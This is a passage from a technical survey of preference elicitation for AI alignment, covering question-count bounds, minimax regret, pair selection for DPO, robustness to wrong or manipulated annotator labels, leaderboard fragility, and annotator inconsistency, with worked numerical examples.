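Max regret measures how good a choice is after the answers arrive, but it doesn't give a useful estimate beforehand of how many questions it will take to reach a given tolerance. This matters when people have limited patience, as they did in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people to compare the results of two ways of allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. The researchers assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of these measures and tried to learn the weights to within ε = 0.05.

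They prove that a minimum number of questions is needed. If each question has three possible answers, *Q* questions can produce at most 3^*Q* different records of answers, and two sets of weights with the same record cannot be told apart. With *d* measures, there are about (1/ε)^(*d*−1) sets of weights far enough apart to need separate records. For six measures and ε = 0.05, that is about 3.2 million, so at least 14 questions are needed, ignoring constant factors. Without the weighted-sum assumption, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of measures.

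An upper limit known beforehand is harder to get. Methods based on minimax regret or on repeatedly cutting away part of the feasible weights certify their accuracy only at the end. Zilberstein and colleagues begin with up to 30 cutting questions and then switch to a *sieving* method. It sorts a random sample of possible results by asking the person to compare them, and uses that order to discard many others without further questions. Its expected number of questions grows at most as

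$$d^2\,\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\,\log\big(d\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

For this study, the expression is about 930, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The method is therefore certain to finish, but the limit is too loose to use for planning a survey.

In practice it needed far fewer questions. The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 on average (range 17 to 74). This average probably understates the burden, because it excludes people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Those who finished then answered ten more randomly chosen questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding those marked "too close to call". In simulations, the method also needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method adapted to learn the weights.

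### Low regret on one set of policies

Zilberstein and colleagues learned the weights because the available allocation policies will change, and a regret bound for one set of policies may not hold for another. Annotator 1 from the section on feature weights shows why. She prefers A to D, so if those are the only two replies available, choosing A has zero regret and there is no reason to ask her anything more. But her source weight could still be anywhere from half to twice her length weight. This matters if the choice is instead between a 600-word reply with no sources and a reply that contains only six citations. The first is worth 2 and the second 4 at one end of her feasible weights, and the values are reversed at the other end. Either choice therefore has a max regret of 2, even though the feasible set hasn't changed.

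Accurate weights remain useful when the set of policies changes. If the estimated weights are within 0.05 of the true ones, and each result is a list of measures scaled to length 1, then the estimated value of any result is off by at most 0.05. The result with the highest estimated value is therefore at most 0.10 worse than the best available, whatever the set of policies. Minimax regret can give the same guarantee if the developer computes it over every conceivable result of length 1. The regret then equals half the squared error in the weights, so keeping the weights within 0.05 requires a regret tolerance of only 0.00125.

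The better target depends on how often the options change. For a single decision among fixed replies, learning the weights precisely wastes questions on differences that cannot affect the choice. Precise weights are more useful to a developer who will reuse the answers for the next model, because its replies may be quite different.

### Selecting pairs before anyone answers

Language-model developers often send annotators a large batch of pairs prepared in advance, so they cannot adapt each question to the last answer. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose the batch. Because generating replies is cheap compared with labelling them, they propose generating many replies to each prompt but paying for labels on only the most useful pairs.

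They measure usefulness by the quality of the policy that DPO learns. Let *J* be the average reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With enough comparisons, and under assumptions that include Bradley–Terry answers, the learned policy $\hat\pi_n$ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

with high probability, where *n* is the number of comparisons and *C* is a constant. The matrix *I* describes how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its behaviour. Σ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and † denotes a form of inverse. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same trace term, on average over possible true parameters, so no method of learning from the same pairs can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

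If there are only two separate directions, the trace is the sum of each direction's importance divided by its share of the comparisons. Suppose the importances are 9 and 1. An even split gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Using three quarters of the comparisons on the first direction gives 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so the same bound requires 20% fewer labels. If the second direction got no comparisons, it would remain unknown however many were made in total.

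The true importances depend on the policy the developer is trying to learn, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the reference policy instead. In simulations, this did almost as well as using the true values. Choosing pairs that the reference policy was likely to generate did worse than uniform sampling.

They also trained GPT-2-large on film reviews with only 175 comparisons, and Pythia-2.8B on about half of the 160,800 pairs in a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies. Both times, the selected pairs gave better results than an arbitrary selection. The evidence for current systems is modest, because both models are small and old, and because a sentiment classifier scored one test and GPT-4.1 judged the other. The larger test also used existing pairs, so it did not measure the benefit of writing extra replies and choosing among them.

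This approach suits a different situation from the current solution strategy. It lets all annotators work at the same time and allows for noisy answers. However, it fits one reward function to everybody, and it gives no practical stopping point because the constant in the bound is unknown. A developer could use it for the first batch and then ask regret-based follow-up questions about a few important replies.

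### Who picks the questions

*Manipulative Elicitation* shows that someone who knows or can guess the annotators' rankings can often choose questions that make a favoured option the minimax-regret choice, even if every annotator answers truthfully.

Suppose the true rankings are those of the first case in the opening example, where A scores 8, B 7, C 3 and D 0. Someone who wants C to win asks each annotator only whether they prefer C to D, and all three truthfully say C. A, B and D could each still be last in every ranking while a rival is first, so each has a max regret of 9. C is above D in every ranking, which limits its max regret to 6. Minimax regret therefore selects C, even though it is only the third-best reply by the true scores.

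The paper proves that any option without the worst possible score can be promoted this way under Borda and most other common voting rules. The only reason D can't be promoted here is that everyone ranks it last. The attack also requires almost no computation.

As a defence, the paper proposes requiring a minimum number of annotators to compare each pair. If Annotator 1 had to compare all six pairs in the example, A's max regret would fall to 5 while C's stayed at 6, and A would win. With such minimums, deciding whether a manipulation exists becomes NP-complete for Borda and other common rules. This is decent protection when there are many options and annotators, but NP-completeness only means that some cases are hard. With four replies and three annotators, a computer could try every set of questions.

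The stopping rule is a more direct defence against selective questions. Such questions can change which option wins, but they cannot push its max regret below its true regret. In the example, C's max regret is 6 points and its true regret is 5. If the developer had committed to a tolerance of 2, she would have had to keep asking, and no set of truthful answers could have made C win.

The tolerance must be fixed before the questions begin. Otherwise, someone who prefers B in the running example could accept a regret of 5 and stop just before asking Annotator 3 the question whose answer would switch the choice to A.

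## Allowing for wrong labels

A single wrong answer removes the annotator's true ranking from the feasible set. The adversary then searches for the worst case only in the remaining set, so max regret is no longer a reliable bound on the actual regret.

### Errors that leave no trace

Some wrong answers produce a contradiction. Suppose Annotator 2, who prefers B to A and A to C, also says that she prefers C to B. No ranking agrees with all three answers, so she has no completions. The group now has 8 × 0 × 12 = 0 combinations, so her cycle empties the feasible set for everybody and leaves max regret undefined.

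A wrong answer that creates no cycle is more dangerous, because it can't be detected from the data. A cycle among different pairs takes at least three answers from one annotator, and nobody in the running example has given more than two. Efficient questioning makes errors harder to notice. Lu and Boutilier's current solution strategy selects only pairs that earlier answers leave open, so either reply is consistent with those answers. The program can therefore reach zero regret on faulty data without producing a contradiction.

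Suppose Annotator 2 meant to say that she prefers A to B. Then nothing has to rank above A or below B in her ranking, so A's largest possible lead over B rises from −1 to 3. The other two annotators also contribute 3 each, so B's max regret rises from 5 to 9. A's strongest rival is still B, whose largest possible leads over A are now 1, −1 and 3 for the three annotators, so A's max regret falls from 6 to 3.

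The loss can be as large as the corrected bound allows. If all three annotators rank the replies A, C, D, B, then this is the only wrong answer of the five, but the method still selects B, which they all rank last.

### Removing the fewest answers

When the answers do contradict one another, a natural repair is to remove as few as possible. For one annotator, this means finding the ranking σ that contradicts the fewest of her answers:

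$$\min_{\sigma}\;\sum_{\text{answers } x\succ y}\mathbf 1\big[\sigma \text{ places } y \text{ above } x\big].$$

Removing any one of Annotator 2's three answers breaks her cycle. The table shows what minimax regret selects after each removal.

| Answer removed | Her remaining order | Choice | Its max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | B, A, C | B | 5 |
| B over A | A, C, B | A | 2 |
| A over C | C, B, A | C | 4 |

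Three equally small repairs select three different replies, and each bound holds only if the developer removed the incorrect label and kept the correct ones. Keeping the completions from all three repairs is safer. The maximum regrets are then 6 for A, 9 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D, so the developer chooses A. But this still assumes that Annotator 2 made only one mistake and the others made none. The method also doesn't correct errors that create no cycle, so B's false bound of 5 would have remained.

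Finding the smallest removal is NP-hard in general. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) instead applies Copeland's rule to the pooled votes, which gives a ranking that contradicts at most five times as many majorities as the best ranking does.

Before ranking, their algorithm looks for corrupted pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the votes on each pair equal the difference between two rewards, so a few corrupted pairs stand out from the pattern that the rest follow. The proof holds when an adversary corrupts at most *n*/(1024μ²) of the pairs involving any one reply, where *n* is the number of replies and μ, which is at least 1, depends on how their rewards are spread. With 500 replies, this limit is below one, so the proof covers no corruption. In simulations with 500 replies and about a fifth of the pairs corrupted, however, the algorithm recovered the ranking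 more accurately than three standard methods. The version covered by the proof needs many votes on every pair, and most reward-modelling datasets have far fewer.

### A budget of wrong answers

A developer who can't tell which answers are wrong may still be able to limit how many are. Let $L_i(a,w,j)$ be the largest lead of *w* over *a* in any ranking that contradicts at most *j* of annotator *i*'s answers. If at most *k* answers are wrong in total, the max regret of *a* is

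$$\mathrm{MR}_k(a)=\max_w\;\max_{j_1+\dots+j_n\le k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(a,w,j_i).$$

The adversary now chooses which answers to reverse as well as how to complete the rankings. Borda leads still add up across annotators, so the program can calculate the gain from each reversal and use the reversal budget where the gain is largest. It has to skip any reversal that would create a cycle.

The table allows for any one of the five answers to be wrong. The fourth column gives the preference the annotator would really hold if that answer were wrong. Where several reversals give the same gain, the column lists one of them.

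| Choice | Rival | Regret with no errors | Most damaging reversal | Gain | Regret with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 | Annotator 2: C over A | 1 | 7 |
| A | C | 1 | Annotator 2: C over A | 4 | 5 |
| A | D | 3 | Annotator 1: D over A | 3 | 6 |
| B | A | 5 | Annotator 2: A over B | 4 | 9 |
| B | C | 3 | Annotator 2: A over B | 4 | 7 |
| B | D | 5 | Annotator 2: A over B | 2 | 7 |
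| C | A | 7 | Annotator 2: A over B | 1 | 8 |
| C | B | 8 | Annotator 3: D over C | 1 | 9 |
| C | D | 4 | Annotator 3: D over C | 4 | 8 |
| D | A | 8 | Annotator 2: A over B | 1 | 9 |
| D | B | 9 | None | 0 | 9 |
| D | C | 6 | Annotator 2: C over A | 2 | 8 |

The max regrets are now 7 for A and 9 for each of the others, so the choice changes from B to A. B's low regret depended almost entirely on Annotator 2's preference for B over A. A's three wins come from two annotators, and no single reversal would undo all three.

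The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. One possible error already expands the feasible set from 384 combinations to 2,688.

| Answers that may be wrong | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With three possible errors, the answers no longer help to choose between the replies.

The developer has to set *k*, the limit on wrong answers, in advance. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, more than one of the five will be wrong about 8% of the time. With 1,000 answers, *k* has to be about 116 to cover all the errors 95% of the time, and the adversary may place all 116 errors where they do the most damage. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) sets the limit as a fraction of the answers, so it grows with the dataset.

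### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking that contradicts at most *k* answers agrees with all the others. The budget therefore gives the same result as removing whichever *k* answers would raise the max regret most. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues study a similar problem: finding the smallest set of votes whose removal changes which language model ranks first on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard.

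Huang and colleagues fit the ranking model once and use a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, because trying every small set of votes would take far too long. They remove the votes that contribute most, refit the ranking model exactly and check whether the order has changed, starting with the pairs of models whose scores are closest. The exact refit confirms every reversal they report, but the approximation can miss others.

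| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

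On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets move a Bradley–Terry score a lot because the model assigns them a very low probability. Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which judged them atypical of users' preferences. But an atypical vote can still be sincere, so this doesn't establish that either label was wrong.

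Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench may be stable because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench is also far more stable than Chatbot Arena when a language model is the judge. The questions and the choice of models probably matter too. MT-bench compares only six models, and a leaderboard is harder to overturn when the top scores are far apart.

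A change of winner also need not mean a large regret, because the order changes most easily when two scores are nearly equal, and choosing the wrong model then causes little regret on average. The result is strong evidence that first place on such a leaderboard is not settled, but much weaker evidence that its users are choosing bad models. In the running example, by contrast, one wrong answer can change the winner and cause the maximum regret of 9 points.

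### Slack in the half-spaces

With a linear reward, a developer can limit the size of the errors instead of their number. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, let each answer miss its half-space by some amount ε and limit the total:

$$w\cdot\big(f(x_k)-f(y_k)\big)\ge-\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k\varepsilon_k\le\Gamma.$$

The set of allowed weights and slacks remains a region with flat sides, so standard optimization methods still apply. For Annotator 1, whose weights sum to 1, slack lowers the minimum length weight and raises the maximum.

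| Slack budget Γ | Range of length weight | Max regret of A | of B | of C | of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

B's max regret is (1 + 8Γ)/3, so it rises linearly with the error budget Γ. At Γ = 1, the two answers exclude no weights. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) similarly found that the worst-case value of the best choice fell as the error budget grew from 0 to 1.

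Vayanos and colleagues argue that slack is less conservative than the limit on the number of wrong answers that Bertsimas and O'Hair used. An error uses little slack only if the person likes the two options almost equally. That is reasonable for hesitation but not for a slip of the finger. If Annotator 1 cares only about length, she prefers D to A by 1, so her recorded preference for A over D would use up a budget of 1 by itself. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) also considers people who misperceive the options, and limits how far the perceived outcomes can differ from the real ones.

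The developer must choose Γ on the same scale as the rewards, which comparisons alone do not determine. Vayanos and colleagues suggest a rule for people whose utility for each option varies randomly with standard deviation σ. For *K* questions and a desired confidence *p*,

$$\Gamma=2\sigma\sqrt{K}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2p-1),$$

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. At 95% confidence, this gives about 7.4σ for ten questions and 74σ for a thousand. The square root comes from adding errors that partly cancel, but slack can't be negative and so never cancels. If the comparisons are close calls, the expected slack needed can reach about 0.24σ per question, or 2.4σ for ten questions and 240σ for a thousand. The rule is therefore generous for a short survey and can be much too tight for a large batch.

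If the budget is too small to reconcile the answers, no weights remain. The smallest budget that leaves some weights measures how poorly the features fit the answers. For the ranking A, B, C, D, which no weights can produce, correct answers comparing A with B and C with D require a budget of 0.5. Slack can therefore hide poorly chosen features as well as wrong labels.

When several people provide comparisons, the developer also has to decide whether they share one error budget. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) gives each expert a separate budget, so the worst case cannot be one in which a single person accounts for all the error.

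### Trying slack with real people

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the slack method on 193 workers from Amazon's online task marketplace. The workers compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, using measures of each policy's efficiency and fairness. Each worker answered one set of questions chosen by the method and an equally long set chosen at random, with unrelated questions in between to clear their memory. In half the design, the random set came first. At the end, the workers chose between two policies the program had recommended, one based on each set of answers.

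The method's questions outperformed random ones by 21% at recommending policies with higher utility. This is good evidence that the method chooses useful questions for people whose answers may be inconsistent. It is weaker evidence about the slack itself, because the program made robust recommendations with both sets of questions. The program also maximized worst-case value instead of minimizing regret.

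There is less evidence about minimax regret with inconsistent people. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 40 people used a regret-based system to choose among 100 apartments, and the researchers checked its recommendations against each person's list of favourites. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) argues that existing minimax-regret methods are unsuitable for inaccurate and inconsistent human feedback. The objection is fair for methods that treat every answer as a hard constraint. Vayanos and colleagues compute minimax regret over a set with slack, but they evaluated their methods in simulations.

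### Sets based on random error

A budget assumes nothing about where the errors fall. If errors are random, some placements are much more likely than others, and the developer can use this to build a smaller set. Suppose each answer is wrong independently with probability ε. A combination of rankings that contradicts *j* of the answers is then less likely to produce the data than one that contradicts none, by a factor of

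$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{j}.$$

The developer keeps every combination whose likelihood is at least a fraction *c* of the highest. With *c* = 0.05, the choice and the strength of the guarantee both depend on the assumed error rate ε. If ε = 10%, each contradiction divides the likelihood by 9, so the cutoff allows one contradiction and the choice is A. If ε = 1%, each contradiction divides it by 99, so the cutoff allows none and the choice is B. If ε = 20%, the cutoff allows two, and A's max regret rises to 8.

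Halpern and Leung's weighted rule avoids the cutoff by multiplying each regret by the relative likelihood of the case in which it occurs. At ε = 10%, B's regret of 9 shrinks to 1 because it occurs only if a label is wrong. B's weighted max regret is therefore 5, compared with 6 for A. The rule selects A only if the error rate exceeds 40%. A developer worried about unlikely but serious mistakes may find the rule too lax, since it gives little weight to a 9-point loss that one wrong label could cause.

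Random and adversarial errors can push the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies and 60 choose A. If an adversary switched ten answers from B to A, the true split is even. But if each answer flips at random with probability 10%, a true share *q* would produce an observed share of 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so an observed 60% points to a true share of 62.5%. Random flips pull majorities towards a tie, so correcting for them increases A's lead.

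The correction also magnifies sampling error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). In this example, the standard error is about 6 percentage points at an error rate of 10% and 12 points at 30%. At 50%, the answers contain no information. The correction requires a known error rate and errors that don't favour one side.

For rewards instead of rankings, the corresponding set contains every reward function *r* whose log-likelihood ℓ is close to that of the best fit $\hat r$:

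$$\{r:\ \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-c\}.$$

Here *c* is a difference in log-likelihood. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error in comparisons of similar replies, but it treats a careless answer about an obvious pair as extremely unlikely. Bukharin and colleagues instead treat a few labels as outliers and penalize the fit for each deviation it allows. Their guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons.

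### Several imperfect sources

Errors can also be systematic, as when an annotator consistently favours longer replies than the developer wants. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, limit the total deviation of such sources. In each of *K* rounds, the algorithm tries a policy, and *M* sources compare the resulting behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Let $p_k^*$ be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the new behaviour in round *k*, and $p_k^m$ the probability that source *m* does. Every source must satisfy

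$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^*\big|\le\omega.$$

If the ideal judge would prefer a reply 90% of the time and a source prefers it only 10% of the time, that round adds 0.8. A limit of ω = 20 therefore allows 25 such reversals per source.

Regret here is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the best policy's chance of beating the reference policy and the chosen policy's chance. Shi and colleagues prove the following rates, up to logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, when the algorithm knows how actions affect the environment.

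| Case | Total regret | With *K* = 10,000, *M* = 4, ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Their algorithm, at most | √(*K*/*M*) + ω | 70 |
| Any algorithm, at least in some cases | the larger of √(*K*/*M*) and ω | 50 |
| Pooling labels as if they were unbiased, at least in some cases | the smaller of ω√*K* and *K* | 2,000 |

Adding sources reduces only random error. Going from 4 sources to 100 lowers the algorithm's bound from 70 to 30, but no number of sources can lower it below 20. The proof of this limit uses two actions, one of which beats the reference policy slightly more often than the other. The sources answer by a fair coin toss whichever action the algorithm tries. If the better action's true advantage is ω/*K*, the sources' total deviation stays within ω, but the algorithm can't tell from the labels which action is better, even with a thousand sources.

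Simple pooling does worse because the fitted model includes the systematic error, while its confidence set allows only for random error. The true preferences can then fall outside that set for many rounds. Shi and colleagues give less weight to comparisons on which the still-plausible reward models disagree strongly relative to earlier evidence, because a biased label could shift the fitted model most in those cases. When the sources are nearly accurate, the weights stay close to 1 and the algorithm gets most of the benefit of averaging.

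If a source is biased at a constant rate, the bound on average regret does not shrink to zero. For example, if a source deviates by 1% on average, ω is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over 100,000, so the bound never falls below about 1% per round. The results also assume that the sources' random errors are independent and that one ideal objective exists, so legitimate disagreement between people counts as error.

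The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω before it starts. Shi and colleagues suggest √(*K*/*M*), which is 50 in the example, because a limit of that size does not change the rate at which regret grows. If the true deviation is smaller, the bound holds with 50 in place of ω. If it is larger, the confidence sets may exclude the true preferences, leaving only the trivial bound of *K* = 10,000.

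## How real annotators depart from the models

Error budgets and noise rates assume that an annotator has a preference and sometimes misreports it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that annotators often have no preference to report. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues the two sets of answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion.

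### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types.

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
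| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's own values or tastes | Train on it |

They propose four checks to tell these types apart. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, show the two replies in the opposite order, or see whether an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value fit together. For comparisons, the first three checks produce simple proportions. If *X* is the set of pairs that annotator *a* judges twice, her consistency over time is

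$$\text{Temp}_a=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1\big[\text{her two answers about } x \text{ agree}\big].$$

Asking an annotator the same questions twice gives a rough estimate of her error rate. If each answer is wrong independently with probability ε, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which is 82% when ε is 10% and 50% when she answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That is enough to catch most people who answer at random, but too few to measure one person's error rate precisely. If she gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%. A developer who wants to set an error budget would do better to pool the repeats of many annotators.

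Repeating a comparison can also miss errors that an annotator makes consistently. Suppose she picks the reply on the left whenever two replies seem equally good. On those pairs she will always agree with herself if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues define a check that reverses the order but report no results for it. Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores.

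### The same reply, scored twice

The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for language models' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't show how common each type is in the dataset, because they looked only at inconsistent scores. The classification also depends on their view of what people could plausibly care about. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could see no reason to prefer one score to another.

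It is harder to say how often annotators contradict themselves. For scores on closely matched items, the paper reports gaps of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in its main analysis, but in 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check. Neither figure reliably measures self-contradiction, because the matching was much stricter for prompts than for replies. Of the 136 pairs with such gaps in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had matching replies, and an annotator can consistently give different scores to different replies.

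### Errors that point the same way

Averaging removes errors only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), allows a small test of this. The same 100 people scored how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for their wording.

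| Subject of the request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Rewording the security question changed many people's scores, some up and some down, and the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor question, the changes were mostly in one direction, so collecting more scores would not remove the 15-point gap. This one-sided shift clearly violates the assumption that errors are independent and balanced, but it comes from one pair of requests, and a single researcher judged which wordings were equivalent.

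Ghafouri and colleagues also scored each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the variance of her ratings within a topic by the variance they would expect if her ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6 points, but the paper's summary reports the full 13.2 points as the shift.

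The paper's other headline figure, 18.6%, overstates how often filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on a request. Li and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two together, although only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Reversals would also be rarer in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, with 64% of their requests coming from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale.

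A deeper problem with the inconsistency score is that PluriHarms contains both mild and serious requests on similar topics. An annotator who carefully separates them will have high variance within each topic, while one who reacts only to the topic will have low variance and look consistent. The results are good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but weak evidence that the excluded annotators answered badly. Some of the gap may be a real difference in how strict people are.

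Developers can't easily screen annotators for inconsistency in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

### From scores to comparisons

Annotators can score inconsistently and still compare replies consistently. An annotator who scores everything 20 points higher on a generous day still ranks the replies in the same order. But a small error can reverse a close comparison. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two replies whose true scores are 10 points apart are then ranked in the wrong order 32% of the time, and two that are 40 points apart only 3% of the time.

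PluriHarms includes four further pairs of requests in which Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be worse than the other, for instance because it targeted younger children. In 8% of cases, an annotator scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. This is close to a real comparison, but the evidence is still indirect because the annotators scored each request without having to choose between the two. Showing them both requests side by side might remove some of these reversals but add errors caused by the order of presentation.

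### Some questions are harder than others

Many corrections for noise use one error rate for every question. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead let the rate depend on the item:

$$\rho(x)=P(\text{recorded label}\neq\text{true label}\mid x).$$

Annotators probably make more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts. The Bradley–Terry model captures part of this, since it predicts more reversals when two rewards are close. But it predicts the same error rate for a pair of long technical answers as for a pair of jokes with the same difference in reward.

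Correcting labels with the average error rate can badly distort the results. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of easy pairs and 38% of hard ones, for an average of 20%. If 70% of people truly prefer A in a hard pair, 54.8% of the labels will favour A. A correction that assumes 20% error raises this only to 58%. If 90% prefer A in an easy pair, 88.4% of the labels will favour it, and the same correction gives an impossible 114%.

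Pan and colleagues estimate the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags recorded labels to which a model assigns a low probability. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between replies, they estimate that 38.97% of samples (125,334 of 321,600) are noisy.

A flag shows that a label is unexpected under the model, but the model may be wrong. The HH-RLHF figure is also open to a more specific doubt. Pan and colleagues' method judges one reply at a time, and 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset, so they seem to have labelled each reply separately as chosen or rejected. But a good reply is rejected whenever its rival is better, so the method could flag a correct label as an error.

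Suppose replies are spread evenly from worst to best, and annotators compare random pairs without making mistakes. A reply that is better than 70% of the others still loses 30% of its comparisons. The best possible predictor that sees only one reply in each pair would therefore disagree with 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab flags only the more confident disagreements, so it would flag some of these correct labels, but fewer than 25%.

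The results on the other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.8% of SHP, which also records preferences between replies, but only 1.4% to 6.1% of three datasets that give each reply its own score or severity level. The 38.97% figure is therefore poor evidence that this share of comparisons in HH-RLHF is wrong. Pan and colleagues' training method sets aside roughly the share of samples that Cleanlab flags, so it could discard many correct labels on HH-RLHF. They flipped some of the labels in the three scored datasets and tested the method on those.

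### One instruction, several meanings

Careful annotators can still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each person could give the same answers every time, so none of the consistency checks would reveal the difference. Finding it requires interviews, or statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups.

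The cause of a disagreement affects what a developer should do about it. If two annotators want different things, the developer has to weigh their interests. If they want the same thing but read the instruction differently, a clearer instruction might remove the disagreement.

People may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they thought it should have.

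### Judging a decision by what was possible

When people compare clips of behaviour, such as a robot's movements, most reward-learning methods assume that they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this "regret", but we call it "shortfall" below to distinguish it from the regret of the developer's own choice.

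Write *V*(*s*) for the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation *s*. If actions have predictable effects, the shortfall of a clip is

$$\text{shortfall}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{reward during the clip}+V(\text{end})\big].$$

The model then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to shortfalls instead of rewards, with the sign reversed, so people are more likely to prefer the clip with the smaller shortfall.

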